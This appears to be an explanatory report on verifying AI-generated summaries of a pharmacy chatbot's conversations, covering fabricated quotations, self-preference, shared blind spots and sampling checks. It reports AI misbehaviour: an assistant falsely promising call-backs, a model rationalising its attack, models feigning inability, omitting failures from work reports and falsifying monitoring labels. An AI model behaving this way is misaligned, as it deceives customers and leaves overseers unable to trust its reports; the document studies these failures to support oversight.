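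Readers can't assume a sentence is correct because the sentences around it are. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, but a third of the references it gave were fabricated or misrepresented, including some in correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning.

Asking a model how confident it is can be an unreliable check, because the answer may depend on how the question is asked. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, researchers asked for the probability that the model's target was real, and it gave 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence. In another test, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. A model defending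 its own attack is an extreme case, but these results are a good reason not to treat a stated probability as a measurement.

Telling a model to admit ignorance may help a little. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested this on generated autobiography, a task far more prone to invention than a usage brief. Without source material, GPT-5.4's accounts failed verification for all 60 sampled days of a person's life. With extracts from that person's records and an instruction to say when it didn't know, they still failed for 50 of the 60.

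Confidence ratings could still help staff decide which sentences to check first, if the low-rated ones are wrong more often. The pharmacy can test this by checking some sentences at each rating. It would probably learn more by asking the model to list the conversations that support each sentence and to search separately for any that contradict it. For the sentence about booked call-backs, staff could then open the listed transcripts and look for the bookings.

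## Quotations that are unrepresentative, altered or invented

Suppose the pharmacy's brief follows its 4% figure for dose questions with the words of a customer: "I've given my little boy twice the dose and I'm terrified." People remember and repeat a line like that because it seems to come straight from the transcripts. It could mislead them through any of these faults:

- Selection: a customer did write it, but hardly any other dose question resembles it. The model may have picked it because it was vivid, well phrased or near the start of the log.
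- Alteration: the customer wrote "i think i gave my son his dose twice is that ok", and the model changed the words. A model can also trim a quotation until its meaning changes, or give it to the wrong speaker.
- Invention: nobody wrote anything like it.

Some designs make invented quotations very likely. Clio's labelling model receives only summaries, so if the pharmacy's staff asked it for quotations, it would have no customer's words to copy, and anything it put in quotation marks would be a paraphrase at best.

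### How often models misquote

The nearest measurements come from models that analysed research interviews and from assistants that answered questions about the news.

In September 2024, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft's Copilot five published datasets on health topics, most of them interviews. A single prompt asked for a complete thematic analysis, which means identifying recurring themes and supporting each one with quotations. The researchers then searched the data for every quotation, first whole and then in parts, and called it fabricated only if they found nothing similar. On average across the datasets, Copilot had fabricated 57.5% of its quotations and changed the wording of another 6.5%. Only 36% were correct. (The paper also gives 44.5% as the rate of fabrication in one place, but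 that is the standard deviation.)

Accuracy varied widely between datasets. The averages imply that Copilot gave about 58 quotations in all, 22 of them correct. It got all 14 right in one dataset and about 8 of 44 right across the other four. A *Correction* (2025) by Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues later replaced incorrect supplementary tables of quotations, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

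People misquote too. Jowsey and colleagues could find only 79% of the quotations in the original researchers' articles word for word in the available transcripts. This understates the researchers' accuracy, because one team had published just 15 of its 54 interviews. In another team's article, a health worker's quoted list of Covid precautions included cleaning used masks, which isn't in the transcript.

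De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that the Copilot test was badly designed because it gave the model too much text and too many tasks at once. De Paoli had GPT-4o read one of the five datasets one interview at a time. None of Copilot's eight quotations from that dataset had been correct. GPT-4o extracted 273 quotations. De Paoli checked 21 and traced them all to the data, though GPT-4o had shortened four.

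This is much better, but with a sample of only 21, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 14%. Both the model and the procedure had changed, so it's unclear which made the difference. De Paoli also argues against scholars who reject such tools, and takes a relaxed view of the shortened quotations. In one, a practitioner complained that there was "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and went on to say "we need to be able to provide". The model's version reads "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". Without an ellipsis to show the cut, this could mean that the service has no need to provide childcare, which is the opposite of the complaint.

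Interviews are longer than most of the pharmacy's conversations and far fewer in number, so the procedures apply to the pharmacy better than the percentages do. Copilot's task was like writing a finished brief from hundreds of transcripts, while De Paoli's was like the earlier stage of reading one conversation at a time. If the staff want quotations, they should collect them when the model reads each conversation.

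The news tests produced lower rates. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity access to its website and had journalists review their answers from December 2024. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations sourced from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then organised a larger test of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. The two overall figures don't show whether the assistants had improved, because the BBC counted quotations and the EBU counted answers, which may contain several.

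Some of the altered quotations in the EBU test changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but in Perplexity's version Türkiye's criteria "remain unmet". ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

These assistants were quoting edited articles, and the speakers were often public figures. Customers' messages contain typos and unfinished sentences, which a model may be more likely to tidy up. All the systems in these tests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may copy more accurately.

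### Genuine quotations and false impressions

Unrepresentative quotations are the most serious of these faults for a reader, because a program can detect altered and invented quotations but will miss unrepresentative ones. Jowsey and colleagues found that Copilot took most or all of its quotations from the first two or three pages of each dataset, though some datasets were more than 150 pages long. Even if Copilot had copied every word correctly, its quotations would have been a poor guide to the rest of the data.

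Suppose 40 of the pharmacy's 4,000 dose conversations concern a suspected overdose. A brief that states the 4% and quotes three frightened parents could be accurate in every line and still lead readers to conclude that customers mostly ask about doses because somebody has taken too much.

Communication researchers have studied this problem in journalism, where reporters often illustrate a statistic with a few individual cases, called exemplars. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) describe the *exemplification effect*, in which exemplars influence people's opinions, and their impressions of others' opinions, more strongly than statistics do. They credit the finding to experiments by Brosius and Bathelt and to work by Zillmann and Brosius. This may be partly because examples are easier to understand and remember than percentages.

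Experimenters usually write several versions of one story. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) used versions of a magazine report on carjacking in which the examples ranged from minimally to extremely distorted and the figures were either precise or imprecise. This design lets researchers separate the effect of the examples from that of the figures.

Statistics still influence readers who also see examples. In *The persuasive effects of statistical evidence in the presence of exemplars* (2000), every participant received the same examples. One group also received statistics supporting the same position as the examples, another received statistics supporting a different position, and a third received no statistics. The statistics substantially affected people's judgements, but affected their attitudes only indirectly. Because the examples never changed,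 the experiment doesn't show whether the examples or the statistics had more influence, but it suggests that a percentage beside a quotation can help.

To correct a false impression about overdoses, the brief would need to say that 1% of dose questions concerned a suspected overdose, preferably in the sentence that introduces the frightened parent. The pharmacy's 4% doesn't correct it, because that figure is the share of conversations that include a dose question. This matters especially in a pharmacy, since personal accounts can have too much influence on people's sense of medical risk, an effect that *The narrative bias revisited* calls narrative bias.

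### When privacy rules forbid quotations

A quotation can identify its author without giving a name. If a customer mentions a rare illness and the school where she teaches, staff at her local branch may know who she is. A firm can avoid this by forbidding quotations and having the model paraphrase, but then the reader has no exact words to look up in the log. "Several parents were anxious about overdoses" could describe 40 frightened messages or 40 calm ones that the model misread as frightened, and searching the log for that sentence would find neither.

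Staff with access can compare a paraphrase with the original. When members of Anthropic's safeguards team did this for Sumers and colleagues, they rated 96% of summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as accurate or mostly accurate. But they were checking whether the summaries were good enough for judging harmful use, so a summary could pass and still make a customer sound more upset than she was.

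Readers also need to know whose words they are reading. Published accounts of Clio put its cluster names in quotation marks, so someone skimming one could easily mistake a model's label for a user's request. In the EBU test, the American broadcaster NPR found that Perplexity had left out quotation marks, so readers could not tell quotation from paraphrase. The pharmacy should put quotation marks only around copied text.

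A usage brief should also avoid composite quotations, which combine several people's statements into one. Jowsey and colleagues suspected that some of Copilot's fabrications were composites. A composite may protect customers' privacy, but it isn't evidence that anyone said those words.

A reasonable compromise is to produce two versions of the brief. The few people allowed to open the logs get one with quotations and transcript numbers, and they check it. Everyone else gets paraphrases, along with how many of them somebody checked against the transcripts and what share held up. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), which offers guidelines for software engineering research, similarly recommends tracing every code (a label that analysts attach to a passage) to a specific part of an interview and reporting the percentage of links that researchers confirmed.

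### Copying and checking the words

The surest way to prevent invented quotations is to have the model return a transcript number and a turn number instead of typing the quotation, and have a program copy the message from the log.

If the model does write out the quotations, a program can check them by *exact string matching*, which means searching the log for the same sequence of characters:

1. The program removes harmless differences, such as capitals, extra spaces and the shape of quotation marks.
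2. It looks for the quotation in the transcript and turn that the model cited.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, it looks for each piece separately and checks that they occur in the right order.
4. It compares the speaker in the log with the speaker in the brief.
5. It sends every failure to a person, who decides whether the model altered the words or invented them.

The turn number matters because a short quotation like "thanks, that's great" could match thousands of messages. It also lets the program read the speaker's name directly from the log, instead of relying on the kind of checker that Sung and colleagues found accepted statements attributed to the wrong speaker. Turn numbers are also a starting point for tracing the brief's other claims, though that takes more than string matching.

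Some failures will be false alarms. A quotation translated from Polish can't match the original message, so the brief should give both. If the firm has replaced names with a marker, the program should search the edited log.

A quotation can match the transcript exactly and still badly misrepresent what the customer said. If a customer writes "i don't think the tablets gave me headaches", a brief could quote only "the tablets gave me headaches". Quoting whole messages prevents most such cuts. For doubtful cases, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the surrounding turns, such as five before and five after, which can be more helpful than reading the entire transcript.

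The program costs almost nothing to run, so it should check every quotation. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, a study that used Copilot, made about five random checks that quotations came from the right participant. Even if all five were correct, up to 45% of the quotations could still have been attributed to the wrong participant.

### Choosing which words to print

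To prevent biased selection, a program should draw the quotations at random within each cluster. For example, it could pick three conversations and copy the first message in each in which the user asks about a dose. The rule has to be fixed because a model that chooses the sentence can still choose the most dramatic one. The program should draw the quotations before the model describes the cluster, so that the model can't choose them to fit its description.

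If 1% of conversations about doses concern an overdose, three quotations chosen at random have about a 3% chance of including one from such a conversation. Most random quotations will be dull, and some will make little sense on their own. Staff may want to redraw until they get livelier ones, which would bring back the bias they were trying to remove.

Random quotations are therefore a bad way to show rare and serious cases. A brief can quote those cases separately, as long as it labels the quotations as hand-picked and states how common such cases are.

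Each general claim should also come with a counter-example, if one exists. Staff can have a model search the cluster for a conversation that contradicts the claim. If the model finds none, the brief should give the number of conversations searched. If it finds one, the brief should still give a count where possible, because one example on each side can make a rare exception look like an even split.

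Here is an invented extract from the pharmacy's brief before these changes:

> Many parents turn to the assistant in an emergency. "I've given my little boy twice the dose and I'm terrified," wrote one. Customers also love the call-back service: "A pharmacist will ring within the hour, brilliant!"

The parent's real message was the calmer one about giving a dose twice. The second quotation is a composite, in which the assistant made the promise and the customer wrote only "brilliant!" After the changes, the extract might read:

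> By the model's count, 4% of conversations included a question about doses. Three of these questions, drawn at random, were "max ibuprofen for a 7 yr old?" (transcript 20718, turn 1), "can i take 2 of these at once" (transcript 47155, turn 3) and "how many hours between paracetamol" (transcript 90342, turn 1). About 1% of dose questions concerned a suspected overdose. Staff chose this example: "i think i gave my son his dose twice is that ok" (transcript 61204, turn 1). When the assistant promised a call-back, it usually sent a booking request. In one exception, it wrote "A pharmacist will ring within the hour" (transcript 88310, turn 6), but the transcript contains no request. Staff have not yet counted such cases.

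The counter-example is one of the 50 phantom call-backs, so the model would have had to check the tool calls to find it.

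## When the model reports on itself

The model that falsely assured 50 of the pharmacy's customers of a call-back also wrote the brief that left those cases out. These two failures may be unconnected, since an unrelated model given the same facet question would probably have lost the phantom call-backs too. But a self-generated brief could go wrong in four further ways:

- self-preference, where the model judges its own replies too kindly
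- shared blind spots, where the model can't recognise a mistake during the conversation and still can't on review
- reluctance to describe harmful content, which leaves the worst conversations with the vaguest summaries
- training that rewards a favourable account, so that the model writes what its readers would like to hear

The main experiments had models judge single answers, code changes or actions, so they are only indirect evidence about usage briefs. In a direct test, the model that produced the transcripts and a different model would each summarise them, and people would check both briefs.

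### Self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to a preference for its own text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later studies. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text usually is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the output of similar systems, so switching to an older model from the same family may not reduce the bias much.

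A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they're better. Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to distinguish this from bias, and found that self-preference was most harmful when the model was wrong.

Khullar and colleagues got around the problem by keeping the work the same and changing only how they presented it. They had models write fixes for software bugs and rate whether each fix was correct, then used the software's own tests to determine which fixes worked. In some runs, the model rated its fix in the same reply or in the next turn of the conversation. In others, the fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

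The ratings were measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher score than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, but fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in the next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. At 0.89, the model put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, compared with one in 100 in a new conversation. Scores rose most for broken fixes when the model rated them in the conversation where it wrote them. When a model rated another model's fixes in the next-turn format, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone didn't cause the drop.

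Some other results were more alarming. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw that planted instructions had led it to write. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help.

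But the bias didn't appear for every model in every setting, and it was modest and inconsistent for open-ended questions. Just telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its scores by less than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues also say the failure is relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript into a new conversation. They didn't test long agent runs, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

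This is fairly good news for the pharmacy, because systems like Clio already give the summarising model each transcript in a new conversation. The staff would lose that protection if they had the assistant assess each chat at the end of the same conversation. That design is appealing because the model has already processed the text, so the extra question takes little compute. The staff would also have trouble noticing the bias if they tested the assessments on another model's transcripts, where it is much weaker.

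Stated authorship has only a small effect, so the common check that relies on author labels can miss other problems. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise the training transcripts of its successor, Opus 4.8, and score the new model on some tests. To check for self-preference, Anthropic tested whether the judge scored work higher when a label attributed it to Claude. A judge can pass that test and still favour text that reads like its own, or share the other model's mistakes.

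Self-preference can also do little to bias a facet that records only what customers wanted. The pharmacy should worry more about a facet that records whether the assistant helped.

### Shared blind spots

Whether the model repeats a mistake when it reviews a transcript probably depends on what caused the mistake. If the assistant gives a customer an out-of-date maximum dose because the model learned the wrong figure, the same model will find nothing wrong in the transcript. A false claim to have booked a call-back may be a lapse, and the model can recognise that the booking request is missing if asked to check for one. Similarly, separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 recognised signs that its target was real, which the model had explained away during its attack.

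The best evidence on errors of knowledge comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted to know whether a model that judges other models gives higher marks to those that make the same mistakes as it does. Counting agreements isn't enough to measure this, because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

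κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so we expect them to agree on 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always coincide. The full version also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

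Goel and colleagues put 8,707 questions from a hard general knowledge and reasoning test to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. Nine models, some of them among the 39, then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41%.

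Part of that correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more like the judges. After the study controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still substantial, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. Smaller judges tended to show a stronger effect. The study can't establish the cause. A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct whoever wrote it, so the correlation could arise without favouritism. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

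Tsui and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models could correct an error that came from outside but failed to correct the identical error in their own output. Those models could evidently recognise the error, so a new conversation might be enough to fix that problem, but it won't help with the out-of-date dose.

### Harmful content and good news

A model trained to avoid harmful material might describe it badly even when asked only to summarise. The evidence is indirect and thin. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research from February 2025 in which Claude models, given a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do, sometimes claimed to lack the ability instead of refusing. A summariser that behaved this way could return "The user asked about medicine safety" for a conversation about an intentional overdose, and staff would not detect the problem by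 counting refusals.

There is also some evidence against this reluctance, since Clio's summaries usually kept a user's more harmful requests even when they left out others. Clio was less accurate on harmful content overall, but that could have other causes. Reluctance also isn't specific to briefs a model writes about its own transcripts, since an unrelated model with similar training might be just as vague. The pharmacy can check for it with little effort by having someone compare the summaries of the conversations that mention an overdose with the transcripts.

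The evidence that training rewards a favourable account is indirect too. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that AI assistants frequently give *sycophantic* answers, which appeal to users but are inaccurate, and that training on human feedback contributes to this. The person reading a usage brief is often responsible for the assistant and would presumably like good news. But a sycophantic model won't always flatter the assistant. If staff ask for "the ten worst failures this month", it may supply ten whether or not there were ten. Staff could ask for the same assessment twice, in hopeful and then suspicious wording, and distrust any finding that changes.

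Models also differ widely in how openly they report problems. Anthropic tested whether models' summaries of coding work mention the failures in it. Claude Mythos Preview left them out 27.6% of the time, and Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. So there may be no general answer to how far models can be trusted to report failures, and a figure measured on one model is a poor guide to the next.

The bias described so far is unplanned, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies of frontier models misbehaving, including one in which a model falsified labels used to monitor AI. A case study can show that this happens but not how often, and it would be a stretch to infer that the pharmacy's brief was falsified when a badly chosen facet is enough to explain the omission. The possibility of falsification still matters for firms whose only record of an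 agent's behaviour is a set of labels written by a model. The models in the four studies came from several developers, so buying from a different company isn't a complete defence.

### Claude's concern score as ground truth

Published reports have already used models to judge related models. For example, Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's 1-to-5 concern score, which Claude assigns, with the results of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They treated Claude's score as *ground truth*, the correct answer against which they judged the classifiers. The correlation across clusters was 0.71.

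A correlation of 0.71 is reasonable agreement, but Claude's scores account for only about half of the variation in the classifiers' results (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Treating Claude's score as the truth means counting every disagreement as a classifier's mistake. The classifier was clearly wrong in some cases, such as the job seekers' CVs, but Claude may have been wrong in others, and the correlation can't distinguish between them.

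Comparing whole clusters can also hide disagreements. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations, and Claude finds ten of them concerning while the classifiers flag ten different ones. The cluster has a rate of 10% on both measures, even though no conversation was flagged by both. And if both measures miss a kind of abuse, a cluster containing it will look harmless on both, which raises the correlation.

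The comparison was still useful as an easy way to find categories that deserved a person's attention. But to learn how accurate the classifiers were, the team would have needed to have people label a sample of conversations, then check both Claude and the classifiers against those labels.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company published the figure alongside three measurements meant to show how fast AI is developing. The 26% comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, for which Anthropic's own models rated the company's work.

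Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and rated work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February.

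The headline figure therefore depends on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. A Slack thread may not record how much direction a researcher gave, especially if some of it happened in conversation. With 90% of the work at AL3 or above, if the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share at AL4 would be about 19% rather than 26%. AL3 tasks would make up 71% of the work, and a tenth of those, about 7% of the work, would have been counted as AL4.

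However, a constant bias of this kind doesn't explain the growth well. If the same rater had moved one AL3 task in ten up to AL4 in February, the February figure would have been well above 1%, unless there was very little AL3 work then. The increase is therefore more convincing than the exact level, provided that Anthropic used the same rating model for both months and its staff hadn't changed how they write about Claude's work. It's also unclear whether a "favourable" account would raise or lower the number. A high share makes Claude look capable, but Anthropic published it while arguing that AI development may be moving too fast.

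Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports any comparison of Claude's ratings with human ratings. That comparison would be the most useful validation, and it could be small. If Anthropic researchers rated a few hundred of their own tasks, the company could see how often Claude placed a task too high on the scale. The word "drives" in Ghaffary's headline also sounds stronger than "leads", which on this scale still includes a human supervisor.

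METR has since reviewed Anthropic's research from the inside, but its findings can't confirm the index's figure of 26%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's report of November 5, 2026, which followed an 11-week investigation. METR estimated that scores on capability tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that people remained in control and that much of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. These findings are consistent with a large and growing role for Claude, but a lab could double its pace whether Claude led 10% of the work or 40%.

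Anthropic also relies on automated review for the safety of this work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks their activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. If the automated reviewers share a blind spot with the agents, reading those 50 cases won't reveal it, because the reviewers chose them. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be a better test.

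### A second model family

Having another company's model read the transcripts removes the self-attribution effect and should reduce self-preference. It helps with blind spots only to the extent that the two models make different errors.

Suppose a scanner built on the pharmacy's own model misses 20% of phantom call-backs, or ten of the 50, and a scanner built on another family also misses 20%. If q is the share each misses and κ measures the overlap as before, the share that both miss is

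q² + κ × q × (1 − q)

If their errors were unrelated (κ = 0), both scanners would miss 4% of cases, or two. With κ at 0.5 they would both miss 12%, or six cases, and with κ at 1 they would miss the same ten. The second scanner recovers eight of the missed cases at best, and four with moderate overlap. Staff also have to check the extra false alarms.

The overlap in models' mistakes may be growing. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the kind a firm would use. The study covers multiple-choice tests and models now well out of date, so it doesn't show how often today's leading models make the same mistakes when they read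 transcripts. But it is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as independent confirmation.

The second model may also be weaker. Replacing a model that misses 20% of the phantom call-backs with one that misses 40% would double the omissions, which is a lot to accept for removing a bias of unknown size. The weaker model could still be worth using alongside the first. If their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss only 8%, or four cases. Another experiment by Goel and colleagues gives some support for adding a weaker model. They trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two made different mistakes.

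Privacy is the hardest drawback to avoid, especially for an AI developer, which would have to send its users' conversations to a competitor. A firm can instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Such models usually lag somewhat behind the best commercial ones, but that matters less for a second reading. The firm could also send out only a sample, with personal details removed, though removing them may make some conversations harder to judge.

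A sample is enough to find out whether the second family is worth paying for. Dubois and colleagues suggest using several models as judges to identify cases that are hard to classify, and the staff could start by reading the transcripts on which the two disagree. To isolate the effect of self-review, they would need transcripts from both models, with each set labelled by people. Suppose the pharmacy's model misses 20% of the faults in its own transcripts and the other model misses 15% of them. In the other model's transcripts, the pharmacy's model misses 12% of the faults and the other model misses 15%. Each model misses more faults in its own transcripts than the other model does, by five points and three points respectively. The average, four points, is the estimated effect of self-review, because differences in the models' ability and in the difficulty of the transcripts cancel out.

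The program that searches the tool calls is a better second check on the phantom call-backs than any model, because it doesn't share a language model's blind spots and no conversation has to leave the firm.

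## Checking the brief's statements against the transcripts

Searching the tool calls tests only one fact about the pharmacy's assistant. To check the rest of the brief, a reviewer has to read transcripts. A reviewer who starts with the brief will tend to look for what it describes, so they should read 50 random transcripts before opening it and note what customers wanted and what went wrong. At two minutes each, this takes less than two hours. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths and reading only the start and end of some, which covers more transcripts in the same time.

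Anything in the notes that the brief doesn't mention may be an omission. Fifty transcripts have a 92% chance of including at least one case of something that happens in 5% of conversations, but only about a 2.5% chance of including a phantom call-back. This early reading therefore mainly helps catch common things that the brief leaves out.

### Splitting the brief into claims

The reviewer then breaks the brief into single claims. "Most dose questions came from worried parents" contains two, since parents might ask most of the questions without being worried. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft method for checking text that a model has produced in several steps, uses three verdicts. A claim is "fully supported" if the source strongly implies all of it, and "inconclusive" if the source is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Every other claim is "not fully supported". This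 includes both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address, so the pharmacy should record which applies.

A long brief may contain 150 claims, which would take a full working week to check at 15 minutes each. The reviewer should mark the claims a decision depends on. If the chain is thinking of advertising its call-back service, the sentence about call-backs needs a full check, and the one about opening hours can wait. It's still worth checking a few unmarked claims at random, because a high error rate among them would cast doubt on the whole brief.

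### Tracing a claim to its source

Each marked claim needs transcript numbers, and a percentage needs a list of every conversation the model counted. A program can check quotations by string matching, but someone has to judge whether the cited transcripts support the other claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson's method automates part of this by working backwards. It starts with the texts the model used to write the final version, has a model pick the sentences relevant to the claim, and gives a verdict. It then moves to the texts behind those, and so on back to the original documents. A program numbers every sentence beforehand, and the model returns the numbers of the ones it picks, so it can't invent a sentence. The model also summarises those sentences, and its summary could contain mistakes. The method bases its verdicts on these summaries until it reaches the original documents, where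 it uses the text itself.

If one level of evidence supports a claim but the level below doesn't, the error probably entered between them. Suppose a cluster description supports the claim "The assistant booked call-backs for customers who asked", but the summaries in that cluster mention only that customers asked. The model that labelled the cluster probably added the bookings, so staff should change the labelling prompt. Staff can trace an error this way only if they saved the summaries and cluster descriptions.

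Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries of 22 books and on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Its strictest setting, which rejects a claim at the first unfavourable verdict, caught 87% of the unsupported claims about the books and 90% of those about the news, but about half of the claims it rejected were supported. A more lenient setting wrongly rejected far fewer claims but missed 29% of the unsupported claims about the books and 44% of those about the news. GPT-4.1 Mini, given a whole book and asked about each claim, caught only 18% of the unsupported ones.

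The strict setting would be useful for deciding which claims a person should read first. Whoever sets it up also has to specify that only a confirmation from the booking system counts as evidence of a booking, not the assistant's claim to have made one.

### Cited and random transcripts

A model can make a correct claim and cite the wrong transcripts for it. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, had models summarise sets of about 100 invented documents and cite their sources. The researchers had planted specific points in the documents, so they knew where each one occurred. Claude 3 Opus covered 76% of the points it should have reported, but scored 22 out of 100 on a citation measure that penalises both wrong and missing references. When it received mainly the relevant documents, its citation score rose to 51, compared with 74 for two people doing the same task.

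These models are old, and newer ones may cite better. But the test shows why staff shouldn't treat a model's list of references as a count of cases, or a wrong reference as proof that the claim is false.

The reviewer should read the cited transcripts, then a random set from the same cluster, as Anthropic's safeguards team did when it reviewed possible misuse. The random set tests whether the cited cases are typical and whether the cluster's name is accurate. When Tamkin and colleagues reviewed Clio's clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. If a third of the pharmacy's random transcripts don't fit, the name is wrong.

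Reading random transcripts is a good way to check a claim about "most" conversations, but a poor way to check "always", because it can easily miss rare exceptions. If 5,000 conversations mention call-backs and 50 of them contain a phantom call-back, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of those 50. The reviewer would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance.

Anthropic's version of this workflow also couldn't detect most omissions, because reviewers opened the transcripts only if the summary indicated a possible violation. If a summary left out the harmful part of somebody's use, nobody would normally have read further. Sumers and colleagues report that the summaries of a user's whole pattern of use were highly reliable, but they give no figure and found the quality of these summaries harder to measure. They then scored the model's harm ratings against the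 judgements of reviewers who had already read the model's account, which may have made the reviewers agree with the model more often. Dubois and colleagues recommend that raters not know the model's verdict or the result the researcher expects.

### Searching for omissions

To find what the brief leaves out, staff have to read conversations that contributed little or nothing to it. These include conversations that no scanner flagged and those in clusters that fell below the minimum size. Staff should also pick more of the longest conversations, those that ended in an error and those in rarely used languages. Fifty from each of these groups would take a few days to read. Because staff chose these conversations for being unusual, they can suggest problems to investigate, but they can't show how common those problems are.

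Large clusters are also worth checking, because they may combine distinct problems. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model sorted material into fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. A reviewer can rerun the clustering on the largest cluster alone to see whether it separates into distinct problems.

Some of the best evidence requires no model. Word counts are a rough check on claims about common topics, and error codes show when a system failed. Complaints reveal faults that customers noticed later, though most people never complain. The sources have different gaps. For example, the booking system's error log would contain nothing about the phantom call-backs, because the assistant never sent a request that could fail.

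Matching two sets of records works much better here. A program searches the assistant's messages for phrases such as "call-back booked" or "will ring" and finds them in, say, 4,300 conversations. It then checks each conversation against the booking system and finds a confirmed booking for 4,180. Staff read the remaining 120 in about four hours. In 70 of them, the assistant only offered a call-back or explained the service. The other 50 are the phantom call-backs.

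The match has found all of them, but the staff can't be sure of that, because the assistant might have promised a call in words the search didn't include. Complaints are a partial check. Suppose 12 customers complained that nobody rang, and all 12 are on the list of 50. If the search had caught only 80% of the cases, the chance of all 12 being on the list would be about 7% (0.8^12). This assumes that the assistant used similar wording with customers who complained and those who didn't.

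### Planted patterns

A planted-pattern test shows whether the process can find a fault that staff know is there. Staff might take 50 conversations in which the assistant correctly said a prescription wasn't ready, edit copies so that the assistant says it was ready, and replace the originals with them. The set of 100,000 conversations then contains a known fault at a rate of 0.05%. Staff produce a brief in the usual way, without telling the model about the test, and check whether the brief reports the fault.

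If the fault is missing from the brief, they can trace the planted conversations through the process to see where it was lost. The summaries may leave out the contradiction, or the cluster label may leave it out even though the summaries mention it. Repeating the test with 500 and then 5,000 planted cases shows roughly how common this kind of fault has to be before it appears in the brief.

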